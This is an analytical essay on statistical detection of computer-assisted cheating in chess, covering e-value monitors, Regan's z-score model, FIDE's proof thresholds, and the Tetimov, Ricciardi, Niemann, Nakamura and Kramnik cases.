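Turk and Polson tested the method on simulated 40-turn games because confirmed cases of cheating are scarce and often disputed. In the simulation, an honest player's moves get worse as the position gets harder, while a fully assisted player's moves get better one turn after the position gets harder. A setting called θ mixes the two patterns, from 0 for honest play to 1 for full assistance, and the simulation adds random noise to every move. It also gives honest and assisted players similar match rates, so the usual totals do little to tell them apart.

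They simulated 400 matches of up to 60 games at each level of help, with the threshold at 100. Discrimination in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen assisted game looks more unusual than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.50 is chance.

| Help | Discrimination, one game | Flagged within 60 games | Median games to a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (θ = 0) | – | 0% | – |
| Subtle (θ = 0.15) | 0.53 | 0.8% | – |
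| Mild (θ = 0.30) | 0.56 | 2.5% | – |
| Moderate (θ = 0.50) | 0.62 | 46% | 27 |
| Heavy (θ = 0.70) | 0.71 | 98% | 14 |

Heavy help raises the natural logarithm of the running product by an average of 0.313 per game. At that rate, the product should reach the threshold of 100 (ln 100 = 4.6) after 14.7 games, close to the median of 14. For moderate help, the same calculation predicts 158 games, but almost half of these players crossed the threshold within 60. When average growth is that slow, most early flags are due to chance variation.

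In a second simulation, which is closer to how a careful cheat behaves, the player took help only on the turns that follow the hardest positions. Over 40 games, the test had almost no power against five or fewer assisted moves per game. Its power was 0.15 with eight assisted moves, 0.79 with twelve and 1.00 with twenty.

A plain count of engine matches could do better than this if the player didn't try to hide the extra matches. By the formula in the previous section, five assisted moves per game over 40 games give an expected z of 5. A single test at the end with a false-positive rate of 1% would catch nearly all such players if their ratings were accurate. The signed areas are therefore mainly useful against cheats who disguise their totals.

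Turk and Polson simulated such a cheat. They first generated honest games with an average loss of 4.27 centipawns, to resemble the play of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player. Then they rearranged the moves in each game so that the best ones fell on the hardest positions. Regan's z-score was −1.05 before and after the rearrangement, so its discrimination was exactly 0.500, while the six areas gave 0.75. Over 40 games, the running product flagged 61% of the rearranged players and 0.3% of the honest ones. The results were almost the same for games modelled on Awonder Liang, a grandmaster rated about 145 points lower. The test also flagged none of 400 honest 46-game runs by a simulated player with a more erratic style, modelled on Hikaru Nakamura.

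The figure had to be 0.500, because the rearrangement leaves the z-score unchanged by design. The simulated players are also not very realistic. The Carlsen-like player matches the engine 47% of the time and the Liang-like player 49%, but Regan expects about 61% from the world elite and a lower rate from weaker players. Honest players should have an average z near 0, but in the simulation their average is −1.05, so the simulation's z-score is only a rough stand-in for Regan's.

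It is also unclear which of the six areas accounts for the result. In the first simulation, the area for difficulty and quality did about as well alone as all six together (0.619 against 0.624 for moderate help), but that simulation had the one-turn delay built in. In the rearranged games, the best moves fall on the hard positions themselves, where this area is a poor indicator, and it rose only from 0.03 to 0.18. My guess is the area for difficulty and matches, but Turk and Polson do not break the result down by area.

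Neither kind of test is enough alone. Turk and Polson compared three detectors on single games by two cheaters. One takes a little help on every move, and the other keeps normal totals but concentrates the best moves in the hardest positions.

| Cheat | Totals only | Signed areas only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little help on every move | 1.000 | 0.592 | 0.987 |
| Best moves on the hardest positions | 0.489 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

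Each detector fails on the cheat that the other one catches, and the combined detector does nearly as well as the better one in both cases. Turk and Polson recommend the combination. The areas score 0.949 on the second cheat here but only 0.75 in the Carlsen-like games, and Turk and Polson don't explain the difference. The exact figures probably depend a good deal on how they set up the simulation.

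### A likelihood ratio would notice too

The proof about rearranged moves applies only to tests that add up the matches and ignore where they happened. A likelihood ratio instead pairs each move with its position, and Regan's model already supplies the probabilities for honest play.

In the four-turn example at the start, suppose a cheat matches the engine 90% of the time in hard positions but only 60% of the time in easy ones, where he slips on purpose. A match in a hard position has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, and a miss in an easy one has a ratio of 0.4/0.1 = 4. Player B's four moves give 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 144, and Player A's give about 0.009. The two players have the same z-score, but the likelihood ratio separates them after four moves, without using the order of the moves.

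These ratios are e-values, so a monitor could multiply them move by move and keep Ville's guarantee. Turk and Polson suggest using Regan's probabilities to generate honest reference games, but they compare their areas only with totals. A likelihood ratio built from the same probabilities would be a stronger baseline and wouldn't depend on a one-turn delay.

Its drawback is that the monitor has to guess how the cheat behaves. If the cheat also takes help in easy positions, the ratio above would count many of the assisted moves as evidence of honesty. Averaging e-values for several kinds of cheating reduces this risk. But with ten kinds, if only the e-value for the right kind grows, it has to reach 1,000 to bring the average to 100.

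### The guarantee depends on the model of honest play

Polson and Zantedeschi stress in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) that a likelihood ratio is an e-value only relative to a particular model of honest behaviour. If that model is wrong, Ville's 1% limit may not hold.

Suppose the monitor bets on a 60% match rate against an expected honest rate of 50%, but an honest player's true rate is 52% because their official rating is about 125 points too low. Each dollar bet then returns 1.008 dollars on average instead of 1. The chance that the monitor's fortune ever reaches 100 dollars for this player can be as high as 6%. If the true rate is above 55%, the fortune tends to grow, and the monitor is certain to flag the player eventually.

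The problem is worse for a monitor that looks for small amounts of help. One assisted move per 40-move game raises the match rate by only 1.25 percentage points. A likelihood ratio designed to detect such a small increase would eventually flag any honest player who stayed underrated by more than about 40 points. Turk and Polson similarly warn that even a different time limit can make honest games look unusual in their own test.

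The limit also applies to each player separately. If a monitor follows 10,000 honest players with a threshold of 100, it may flag up to 100 of them. Turk and Polson propose averaging the e-values of all the players, which keeps the overall rate at 1%. A high average is evidence that somebody cheated, but it doesn't identify the player.

### How a cheat could adapt

A cheat can delay detection by playing honestly first, because honest games shrink the running product. In Turk and Polson's simulation, each honest game lowers its logarithm by about 0.29, so 60 of them reduce the original dollar to about one 40-millionth of a dollar. A player who then starts taking heavy help would need about 71 games to reach the threshold, compared with 15 for someone who cheated from the start.

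The monitor can fix much of this by dividing the dollar into ten stakes of ten cents and placing a new one every ten games. The total is an average of ten e-values, so the guarantee still holds. If a cheat starts after game 60, the stake placed at that point has to grow a thousandfold, which takes about 22 games. Ramdas and Wang list such averages as a test for a change at an unknown time.

The same method can be applied to a case in Regan's slides, in which a player seems to have cheated only in games 5 to 8 of a nine-game tournament. Such a tournament contains 45 possible runs of one or more consecutive games. If the monitor divides its stake equally among them before the event, the suspicious run needs an e-value of 4,500 to bring the average to 100 by itself. Someone who picks out the run afterwards and uses a threshold of 100 loses the method's guarantee on the false-alarm rate.

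A cheat who knows about the signed areas can also work around them. The area for difficulty and quality is a weighted sum, so the cheat can cancel an assisted move by making a slip with the same weight. But the cheat would need to know how the monitor measures difficulty and keep track of several sums during the game.

There is a simpler way to evade the test. A reader of *Littlewood's Law* suggested in 2013 that a player called Bob could train a program on his own games and have it play like a slightly stronger Bob. Regan replied that an undeveloped part of his model could produce such a program, a "Randomized Bob+200". It would make more mistakes in hard positions than in easy ones, as an honest player 200 points stronger would, so the order of its good and bad moves would look normal. Bob's match rate would be about three percentage points too high for his old rating. At 40 moves per game,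 the expected z would reach 5 after about 150 games, but his rating would have risen to match his play long before then.

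## How much statistical evidence is enough to punish

Every test described so far produces a number, and someone has to decide how high that number must be to justify a ban. FIDE does this in its Fair Play Regulations. Its Council approved the current version on 10 November 2024, and it took effect on 18 November. It sets three thresholds for the combined z-score from Regan's model.

| Use of the score | Threshold | Honest performances that reach it by luck |
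|---|---|---|
| Sole evidence, over the board | 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Sole evidence, online | 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 |
| Support for other evidence | 2.50 | 1 in 160 |

A performance usually means one player's games in one tournament, though FIDE also accepts a score from a single game or from several tournaments combined. A score above one of the first two thresholds creates a "presumption of cheating". If FIDE's Fair Play Commission then starts disciplinary proceedings, the player has to show their innocence, whereas normally FIDE has to prove its case. In online chess, FIDE can also use other evidence, such as a video or the opinion of chess experts, to find against a player whose score is too low for the presumption.

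The thresholds are fairly new. FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2018) had none. FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2020), a proposal to that year's congress, set a single threshold of 4.25 and let a player rebut the presumption by showing that fair play was more likely than not. The three present figures appeared in the final draft of FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2022), and FIDE's *Table of Changes* (2024) lists only wording changes to that article. In December 2025, FIDE (2025) updated the Fair Play Commission's definitions and its rules on finances and titles. FIDE (2026) lists decisions up to the General Assembly of September 2026, which include a working group on sanctions but no new thresholds.

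### Comfortable satisfaction

FIDE takes its standard of proof, "comfortable satisfaction", from the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the international tribunal for sporting disputes. This standard lies between the usual civil standard, that a claim is more likely true than not, and the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. It moves closer to the criminal standard as the charge becomes more serious. In FIDE's *Motivation*, the published reasons for the two convictions of 2017, the Ethics Commission treated computer cheating as a kind of fraud, which requires proof close to the criminal standard.

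The 2024 regulations define comfortable satisfaction as a probability of guilt between 99% and 99.9% (odds between 99 to 1 and 999 to 1). That leaves very little room above it for the criminal standard, which is supposed to be stricter. FIDE's disciplinary chambers still apply comfortable satisfaction as a judgement about all the evidence. One chamber did so in FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), the decision on Kramnik, and also noted that "scientific truth and legal liability are distinct concepts".

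### From a z-score to the odds of guilt

The 1 in 3.5 million for z = 5 is the probability of that score if the player is honest, not the probability that a player with that score is honest. The Ethics Commission warned against confusing the two and called the figures that come with z-scores "face-value odds". In *Littlewood's Law*, Regan interprets them as the rate at which a policy of punishing everyone with such a score would punish by mistake.

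Converting one probability into the other requires the base rate of cheating. If one player in 10,000 cheats, as Regan estimates, 3.5 million over-the-board performances will include about 350 by cheats. About one honest performance will score above 5 by luck. If every cheat also scores above 5, the odds that a player above that threshold is guilty are 350 to 1. At his higher estimate of one in 5,000, the odds are 700 to 1.

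In online chess, about one honest performance in 94,000 scores above 4.25. If one player in 50 cheats, 94,000 performances include about 1,900 by cheats, so the odds that a score above 4.25 came from a cheat are about 1,900 to 1. FIDE gives "about 1,000-to-1", which is the result if 1% of players cheat.

### How many cheats would reach the threshold

These figures assume that every cheat reaches the threshold. The full formula for a base rate b is

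$$\text{odds of guilt} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{score above threshold} \mid \text{cheat})}{\Pr(\text{score above threshold} \mid \text{honest})}.$$

The numerator of the second fraction is the test's power, which FIDE's published odds leave out. If only one cheater in 100 scores above 5, the number of guilty players above the threshold falls from 350 to 3.5, while the number of honest players stays at one.

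| Share of cheats above the threshold | Over the board, 1 in 10,000 cheat | Over the board, 1 in 5,000 cheat | Online, 1 in 50 cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 350 to 1 | 700 to 1 | 1,900 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 35 to 1 | 70 to 1 | 190 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.5 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

If the base rate of cheating over the board is one in 10,000, at least 28% of cheats must score above 5 for such a score to meet FIDE's minimum odds of 99 to 1. Online, 5% would be enough. Nobody knows the real shares, because they depend on how cautiously people cheat, and cautious cheats go uncounted.

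The base rate may partly make up for this. If Regan's figure of one in 10,000 mostly reflects blatant cheats, many of whom would score above 5, then the first row of the table is roughly right, and there are also an unknown number of cautious cheats it doesn't count. If the figure is an estimate of all cheats, the lower rows may be more accurate. Regan says only that it is the most common estimate and that it is consistent with his experience and data.

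There is another difficulty for a player who barely crosses the line. The odds in the table are for everyone above the threshold taken together, including players with scores of 7 or 8. Suppose a cheat's score varies around an expected value δ, with a standard deviation of 1, as an honest player's score varies around 0. The likelihood ratio for a score of exactly z is then

$$\exp\left(\delta z - \tfrac12\delta^2\right),$$

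which is largest when δ = z, where it equals exp(z²/2). A score of exactly 5.00 therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by at most about 270,000, whatever mixture of bold and cautious cheats there may be. With a base rate of one in 10,000, the odds come to at most 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. Even with one in 5,000 they are only 54 to 1. To guarantee FIDE's own minimum of 99% at the lower base rate, the threshold would have to be at least 5.25. The online rule does better on this measure, since a score of exactly 4.25 can give odds of up to 170 to 1.

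### Watching a hundred thousand performances

Regan estimates that players give nearly 100,000 performances a year in FIDE events with prizes. If all these players were honest, about three performances a year would exceed z = 4, and about one would exceed 4.25. A score above 5 would occur once in 35 years. If one player in 10,000 cheated, about ten performances a year would be by cheats. Even if all ten scored above 4, about a quarter of the players above that threshold would be innocent.

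In 2013 Regan proposed measuring rarity in weeks of *The Week in Chess*, a free online roundup that then covered about 1,000 performances a week. At that rate, a z of 4 appears by luck about every seven months, and a z of 5 about every 60 years. The Ethics Commission adopted the same unit in 2018. It is easier to grasp than odds of 32,000 to 1, and it makes clear that some honest player will eventually get such a score.

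The evidence needed also depends on how a player came under suspicion. Regan compares players to marbles of varying brightness. A marble drawn blindly from a bag of 100 is unlikely to be very bright, but the brightest of the 100 should be. Testing a player because of surprisingly good results is like picking the brightest marble. The best of 1,000 honest performances in an ordinary week will have a z of about 3.1, and it is probably the one people are talking about. If a test prompted only by good results gives z = 2.50, Regan advises doing "absolutely nothing". FIDE similarly treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the unsupported assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating.

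The same score of 2.50 implies a much higher probability of cheating if an arbiter singled out the player for another reason, such as a phone. Suppose the other evidence alone makes the probability of cheating 10%, and half of all cheats would score above 2.50. An honest player scores that high about once in 160 performances, so the score multiplies the odds of cheating by 80 and raises the probability to 90%. If the probability started at one in 10,000, the same score would raise it to less than 1%.

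This multiplication requires the two kinds of evidence to be independent, which they often aren't. Arbiters watch the leaders of a tournament more closely, and an unlikely leader most closely, so they notice odd habits in that player that they would miss in someone on a lower board.

### The price of a strict threshold

A high threshold protects honest players but lets most cautious cheats go. The next table compares four thresholds for two cheats with expected z-scores of 2 and 4 over one tournament. The formula for selective engine use gives these expected scores for a little over four and a little over eight assisted moves per game, respectively, in a nine-game tournament.

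| Threshold | Honest players above it per 100,000 | Expected z of 2: chance of crossing | Expected z of 4: chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 620 | 31% | 93% |
| 4.00 | 3 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 4.25 | 1 | 1.2% | 40% |
| 5.00 | 0.03 | 0.13% | 16% |

The first cheat needs three standard deviations of luck to get from 2 to 5, which happens in about one tournament in 740. Even for someone who plays 25 tournaments a year, that is about once every 30 years. Using an engine for four moves in every game is substantial help, but a player who does it is unlikely to be punished under a rule that considers only the moves from a single tournament.

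FIDE can pool several tournaments, and this player's expected z reaches 5 after six or seven, provided the cheating continues at the same rate and the rating is accurate. But at such high thresholds, even a small rating error greatly changes the false-positive rate. Over 250 decisions, an honest player who is 100 points underrated will exceed a z of 5 about 12 times as often as the table implies.

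In 2013, Regan first argued for a threshold of 5.00, and said it might come down to 4.75 or 4.50. He noted that physicists require five standard deviations before announcing a discovery. But the first statistical cases to reach a FIDE tribunal had scores below 5.

### Tetimov at Benidorm

Ivan Tetimov, a Bulgarian rated 2158, entered a tournament for players rated under 2300 in Benidorm, Spain, in late 2014. After nine of the ten rounds, he led the field of 167 players with 8 points from seven wins and two draws. His expected score under the Elo formula was about 4.

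During the last two hours of Tetimov's ninth game, the arbiters noticed that he kept his left thumb over his left ear while using his right hand to move the pieces and write down the moves. After he won, the chief arbiter, Valerio de la Cruz, told him he had to submit to an inspection. De la Cruz examined the right ear with a torch and found nothing. When he turned to the left ear, Tetimov became very nervous and refused to continue. The organisers expelled him, though they let his ninth-round win stand.

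Tetimov said he spoke little Spanish and had not understood that refusing would have consequences. He also said the tournament director had told him he could refuse, that the friend he had named as a witness was absent, and that he felt offended. De la Cruz replied that Tetimov had gone through an inspection at another tournament that August and had asked for his sanction letter in Spanish. FIDE's investigators believed he had a tiny receiver in his left ear, but nobody found a device.

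The Ethics Commission thought this was strong grounds for suspicion but not enough for comfortable satisfaction. It wrote that it might have had to acquit him without the statistics.

Regan analysed 288 of Tetimov's moves with Rybka 3. To give Tetimov the benefit of the doubt, Regan raised his rating from 2158 to 2260. He added the 78 points Tetimov had gained at Benidorm, as if they were honestly won, and another 24 for uncertainty. The combined z-score was still 4.52, which an honest player would reach about once in 300,000 performances.

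### Ricciardi at Imperia

Arcangelo Ricciardi, an Italian rated 1829, was seeded 35th of 63 players at a 2015 chess tournament in Imperia, Italy. After seven rounds he led with five wins and two draws, having beaten opponents rated 2407 and 2378. He scored 6 points in those seven games, whereas the Elo formula gives him an expected score of 0.8.

These results led the chief arbiter, Jean Coqueraut, to start watching Ricciardi, who wore a thick, dark shirt buttoned to the top in a warm room without air conditioning. He sweated heavily but never got up, and a woman who regularly accompanied him brought him tissues. He sat rigidly with his arms folded and his right thumb under his left armpit, and kept a water bottle in front of his chest. He often looked away from the board while thinking, and blinked rapidly before making a move. In complicated positions he took about the same time over every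 move. After his games, he declined to analyse them with his opponents.

After the fifth round, arbiters searched Ricciardi and found nothing in his pockets, but he would not take off his shirt. Before the eighth round, after other players complained in writing, the arbiters asked him to walk through a metal detector, and it went off. They found a pendant under his shirt with wires running to a small box beneath his armpit, all sewn to his undershirt. Ricciardi called the pendant a lucky charm, refused to let anyone inspect it closely, and left the tournament. The officials suspected that the pendant contained a camera, and that an accomplice with a computer was sending back moves in Morse code, which Ricciardi was decoding when he blinked.

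Ricciardi's lawyers argued that nobody had shown the apparatus could communicate with anyone. They said the rest of the case was only statistical, and credited his results to skill, helped by yoga and meditation. The commission accepted that nobody had proved what the apparatus could do, but noted that Ricciardi had not explained the box, the wires or his efforts to hide them. It concluded that this evidence was "probably sufficient" for a conviction even without the statistics.

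The sample was small, at 124 moves from six games. The seventh game was too short to use. Regan first assumed a rating of 1900 and later raised it to 1950, which lowered each of his three test scores by about a quarter of a point. The final combined z was 4.37.

### Four engines and one outlier

Regan repeated both tests with three other engines.

| Engine | Tetimov: z | Tetimov: intrinsic rating | Ricciardi: z | Ricciardi: intrinsic rating |
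|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 3 (official) | 4.52 | 3105 ± 105 | 4.37 | 3070 ± 235 |
| Houdini 4 | 4.50 | 3070 ± 130 | 4.99 | 3125 ± 285 |
| Komodo 10.2 | 4.69 | 3030 ± 175 | 5.13 | 3095 ± 345 |
| Stockfish 7 | 3.00 | 2900 ± 155 | 4.22 | 3035 ± 260 |

Ricciardi's scores are all above 4. For Tetimov, three engines give similar scores, but Stockfish's is at least 1.5 lower than the others. The commission called the Stockfish result "slightly anomalous", which seems too mild for a gap that large. Most of the gap comes from the test that counts how often his moves matched the engine's, on which he scored 4.85 with Komodo and 2.33 with Stockfish. On the average scaled difference, he scored 4.07 and 3.46. Apparently he made few large errors by Stockfish's evaluation but often played a good move other than its first choice.

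The outlier matters more for Tetimov than it would have for Ricciardi, because the commission needed the statistics to convict him. By the formula above, a z of 4.52 multiplies the odds of guilt by at most about 27,000. For the odds to reach 99 to 1, the covered ear and the refusal had to raise the probability of cheating from one in 10,000 to only about one in 270, which they surely did. The Stockfish score, a z of 3.00, multiplies the odds by at most 90, so the physical evidence alone would have had to make cheating more likely than not.

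Three of the four engines, including the one Regan had chosen as the official test, gave the higher figure, so the conviction looks reasonable. But Regan went further and told the commission that the likelihood of fair play was below one in 300,000. That would be true only if the physical evidence by itself made guilt about 11 times as likely as innocence, and the commission thought the evidence was much weaker than that.

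The commission gave both players two-year bans, with Ricciardi's backdated to run alongside his Italian one. In introducing its reasons, the commission called the statistics decisive in both cases, but its analysis supports this only for Tetimov. Under the present rules, both players' official scores would fall below the 5.00 needed for a presumption of cheating but far above the 2.50 needed to support other evidence (2.75 under the guidelines of the time). FIDE now treats a refusal to be searched as a violation in itself, so it could punish someone in Tetimov's position without proving that he cheated.

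### What the accused has to explain

Watkins, the commission's independent expert, compared Regan's test with the Athlete Biological Passport, a World Anti-Doping Agency programme that monitors an athlete's blood values over time for changes that are hard to explain naturally. The programme can lead to a doping case without a positive drug test. According to Watkins, the Court of Arbitration for Sport has held that an abnormal statistical result does not by itself mean the athlete doped, but that the athlete must explain what caused it.

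The commission applied the same idea to chess. A high enough z-score shifts the burden to the player, who will normally lose if they offer no reasonable explanation. Watkins suggested that the player could defend themselves by challenging the rating that Regan used, showing that they had prepared the moves at home, or presenting a rival analysis with a different conclusion. He thought a rival analysis would carry more weight than an attack on how Regan's model works.

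Nobody tested this in 2017. Tetimov and Ricciardi did not attend the hearing in Madrid, which Ricciardi said he could not afford to travel to, and neither submitted a statistical analysis. The commission therefore accepted Regan's model as a precedent after hearing from Regan and an expert who supported his approach, but from nobody who opposed it. An expert for Tetimov would probably have started with the Stockfish result.

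The comparison with blood tests is also weak because an honest chess player may have no way to explain a high score. Altitude and illness can change an athlete's blood, and a doctor can look for signs of either. Some honest players with high scores can likewise point to a cause, such as an outdated rating. But a player who simply had the luckiest week in 35 years has no such evidence to show a tribunal, and since 2022 the rules have required that player to prove their innocence.

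In 2013, Regan suggested a way around this problem. As a condition of competing, players could agree to accept a sanction if they exceeded a statistical threshold, much as cyclists accept limits on their blood values. FIDE would then not need to make a formal finding of cheating. An honest player who exceeded the threshold by chance would still lose prize money or playing time, but would not be ruled a cheat.

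## Three accusations and what the statistics could say

The arbiters at Benidorm and Imperia noticed odd behaviour before anyone calculated a z-score. In three later disputes among much stronger players, the accusers started from a surprising result or from statistics of their own, and nobody found a device. The accused players had little but statistics to defend themselves with.

### Carlsen and Niemann

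On 4 September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, beat Magnus Carlsen at a tournament in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew the next day with a cryptic tweet that most people read as an accusation. Two weeks later he resigned an online game against Niemann after making one move, and then said publicly that he believed Niemann had cheated more than he had admitted. The win was an upset but not an extraordinary one. Niemann was rated 2688 and Carlsen 2861, which gives Niemann an expected score of 0.27.

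Niemann admitted cheating in online games at 12 and 16, and said he had not cheated since. The organisers tightened security and found nothing on him. They also asked Regan to check his recent games. According to Time, Regan found that Niemann had played more aggressively than the rest of the field but within the expected range for his rating, and Regan did not present this as an exoneration.

Other accounts made the finding sound stronger. ChessBase (2022) interviewed Regan about two years of Niemann's games, online and over the board, and summed up his verdict as "no reason whatsoever" to suspect cheating. A popular theory among amateur analysts was that Niemann did better when organisers broadcast his games live, which would let an accomplice follow them. Regan had not analysed broadcast and unbroadcast events separately, but said that his data contained too many broadcast games, if anything,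 and still looked normal. That argument works only against help large enough to shift the totals. Another popular theory concerned Niemann's win at the Capablanca Memorial. Regan found that Niemann's accuracy there was almost exactly what his rating predicted, and that his opponents had played worse than usual.

Chess.com published a 72-page report on 4 October, concluding that Niemann "has likely cheated in more than 100 online chess games", some of them for prize money. It called the rise in his over-the-board rating extraordinary and listed some over-the-board tournaments that deserved a closer look, but said it had no concrete evidence of cheating in any over-the-board game, including the one against Carlsen.

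Regan largely endorsed the report. According to the Los Angeles Times, he told Chess.com's investigators he believed Niemann had cheated in 2015, 2017 and 2020, but he had seen no evidence of cheating since then. This seems consistent with his ChessBase interview, because the two years he discussed there began in September 2020.

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million later that October. His lawsuit also cited Regan, who complained that it "overstretched" his statements. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the parties settled that August without resolving who was right. Chess.com let Niemann play on its site again but stood by its report. Carlsen acknowledged the report's statement that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in his game against Niemann, and said he was willing to play him in future.

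Regan does think the confession matters. He compares chess players to golfers: if thousands tee off, somebody will hit a hole in one. But if someone had put a black mark in the jackets of 10 out of 5,000 golfers beforehand, and one of those 10 hit the hole in one, that would be a real coincidence. Niemann's confession is like that mark, in that it would have made an extreme z-score much more incriminating, but Regan found no extreme score in Niemann's over-the-board games.

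### What a normal score is worth

A normal z-score is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a cheat would have been unlikely to get one. Suppose that the probability of cheating, based on other evidence, is 20%, and the player then scores z = 0 over nine games, exactly what is expected of an honest player. Under the earlier assumptions for selective use (40 scored moves per game, half of which an honest player would match), a cheat who takes k engine moves per game has an expected z of δ = k√(9/40). The score of 0 multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(−δ²/2).

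| Suspected help per game | Expected z over nine games | Probability of cheating after z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 0.5 | 18% |
| 2 moves | 0.9 | 14% |
| 3 moves | 1.4 | 8% |
| 5 moves | 2.4 | 1.5% |
| 10 moves | 4.7 | 0.0003% |

The normal score practically rules out cheating on ten moves per game but hardly affects the suspicion of cheating on one. If the organiser announces only that the score was below 2.50, the threshold at which FIDE lets a score support other evidence, the public learns even less. The probability that the player cheated on two moves per game then falls from 20% to 19%.

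Statistics from the single game that started the dispute could settle even less. A player who takes three moves from an engine in one game has an expected z of about 0.5, so a normal score would lower a 20% suspicion of cheating only to 18%.

More games help if the cheating is regular. Over 200 games with one assisted move in each, the expected z is 2.2, and an observed z of 0 would bring the probability down to 2%. But for a player who gets help with one move in every tenth game, the expected z over the same 200 games is 0.2, and the probability would stay close to 20%. These figures also assume that engine moves have not already raised the player's rating.

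So Regan's finding is strong evidence against Niemann copying an engine throughout his over-the-board games, but only weak evidence against his receiving an occasional signal. Most of the serious suspicion was about occasional signals. By the same arithmetic, if a player whom nobody had good reason to suspect had a one in 10,000 probability of cheating before the test, a normal score leaves that probability the same or slightly lower. The test's failure to rule out a rare signal is no reason to raise it.

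Several grandmasters have complained about this weakness. Caruana objected that a cheat he knew of had passed the test. The Russian grandmaster Evgeny Gleizerov went further and called the use of algorithms a "smokescreen". He thinks they catch elementary cheats but make it easier for smart ones to hide, for example by consulting a computer only occasionally or by choosing its fourth- or fifth-best move. The fourth-best move is often bad, so choosing it can weaken the cheat's play, but the test has little power to detect occasional consultation. His "smokescreen" complaint is also partly justified if organisers or fans treat a normal score as proof of honesty.

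Regan concedes that someone who cheats once or twice per game could escape detection. Richard Smith, a statistician at the University of North Carolina, told Time that Regan's approach was sound and "fairly conservative", and that a lower bar would produce far too many false claims. Smith's defence is compatible with Gleizerov's complaint, because Regan's choice to protect honest players from false positives also leaves some honest players unable to clear themselves with a normal score.

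### Nakamura's 45½ points out of 46

Niemann's lawsuit also named Hikaru Nakamura, a five-time United States champion who had discussed the suspicions on his video stream. In late 2023 Nakamura was himself accused, after scoring 45½ points in 46 blitz games on Chess.com. Kramnik, the former world champion whom Topalov's team accused in 2006, questioned the streak because it was so improbable.

The probability of such a streak depends on the opponents' strength. The next table shows the chance of winning 45 games in a row, close to Nakamura's result, for three rating leads. It treats the expected score from the Elo formula as the chance of a win and ignores draws. The last column shows the average number of winning streaks at least that long in 10,000 games at that rating lead.

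| Rating lead | Chance of a win | 45 wins in 45 chosen games | Such streaks in 10,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 1 in 230,000 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 85% | 1 in 1,600 | 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 1 in 73 | 12 |

With a lead of 300 points, an honest player who plays 10,000 games should expect about one such streak. Someone who looks through the whole record, finds the streak and then calculates the probability for those 45 games alone will get 1 in 1,600. That figure is right for games chosen in advance, but far too small for a streak chosen because it was the best one.

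Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024) criticised both men in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*. They wrote that Kramnik had committed the prosecutor's fallacy by confusing the probability of the streak if Nakamura was honest with the probability that he was honest given the streak. To calculate the second probability, they combined the evidence from the streak with a prior probability based on an assessment by Viswanathan Anand, and concluded that there was a 99.6% chance that Nakamura had not cheated.

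That leaves a 0.4% chance that he had, or odds of 1 to 249. Because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, any change in the prior odds changes these final odds by the same factor. If Anand's assessment understated the odds of cheating by a factor of ten, the probability of honest play falls to 96%, and if it understated them by a factor of a hundred, to 71%.

A smaller error, by a factor of two or three, would still leave the probability of honest play at about 99%. But Regan's estimates of the base rate over the board and online differ by a factor of at least 50, so starting from the wrong population could give a quite different answer. The right population is hard to choose for a famous player, since few of the cheats in the online figure resemble Nakamura. The likelihood ratio is also uncertain, because it requires an estimate of how often a cheat of Nakamura's strength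 would produce such a streak.

Nakamura had replied that Kramnik was cherry-picking. Maharaj and colleagues object that this reply violates the likelihood principle, which says that the evidence data provide depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis, not on why the analyst looked at them. This seems too harsh on Nakamura, because the principle applies to the data as a whole and Kramnik's argument used a selected part.

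For example, suppose an honest player would win 85% of these games and a cheat 95%. Each win has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so 45 wins in a row multiply the odds of cheating by about 150. If the record also contains another 54 games, with 44 wins and 10 losses, the ratio for all 99 games is 0.34, which favours honesty, so leaving out the losses reverses the conclusion.

An accuser could answer that the player cheated only during the streak. That hypothesis is legitimate, but in a record of 10,000 games, a streak of cheating could have started at almost 10,000 places. A Bayesian with no reason beforehand to suspect one place more than another must divide the prior among them all, so the factor of 150 contributes only about 0.015 to the overall ratio. This is Nakamura's objection in Bayesian form, and it works the same way as dividing a stake among all the possible runs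 of games in a tournament.

Chess.com found no cheating. FIDE's Fair Play Commission later consulted Regan, David Smerdon (an economist and grandmaster) and Jeff Sonas (a chess statistician). It also drew on an analysis of Nakamura's streaks by the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal. According to FIDE's ruling of July 2026, they agreed that the streaks were consistent with normal human play. Smerdon applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found nothing beyond ordinary statistical variation.

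Kramnik replied that the experts had misunderstood him and that he looked for "overperforming streaks", not winning streaks. The distinction could matter, since 45 wins against opponents rated 400 points lower are much less surprising than 45 wins against opponents rated 200 points lower. But measuring performance against expectation would not remove the problem of picking the best streak from a long record.

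### The case against Kramnik

Kramnik later published statistics about many other players. In November 2025, the FIDE Management Board complained about posts going back to September 2023, most of them about Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly blitz tournament for titled players. In May 2024, for instance, he listed twelve top players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays". Some of his measures, such as "time under 10 seconds", had no clear definition. According to the complaint, he often put figures next to a player's name and invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

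David Navara, a Czech grandmaster, told FIDE that the accusations had caused him panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and that his rating had dropped by 68 points. Kramnik denied accusing Navara of cheating and said Navara had misunderstood a tweet. He also sued Navara and two chess websites in Geneva for defamation.

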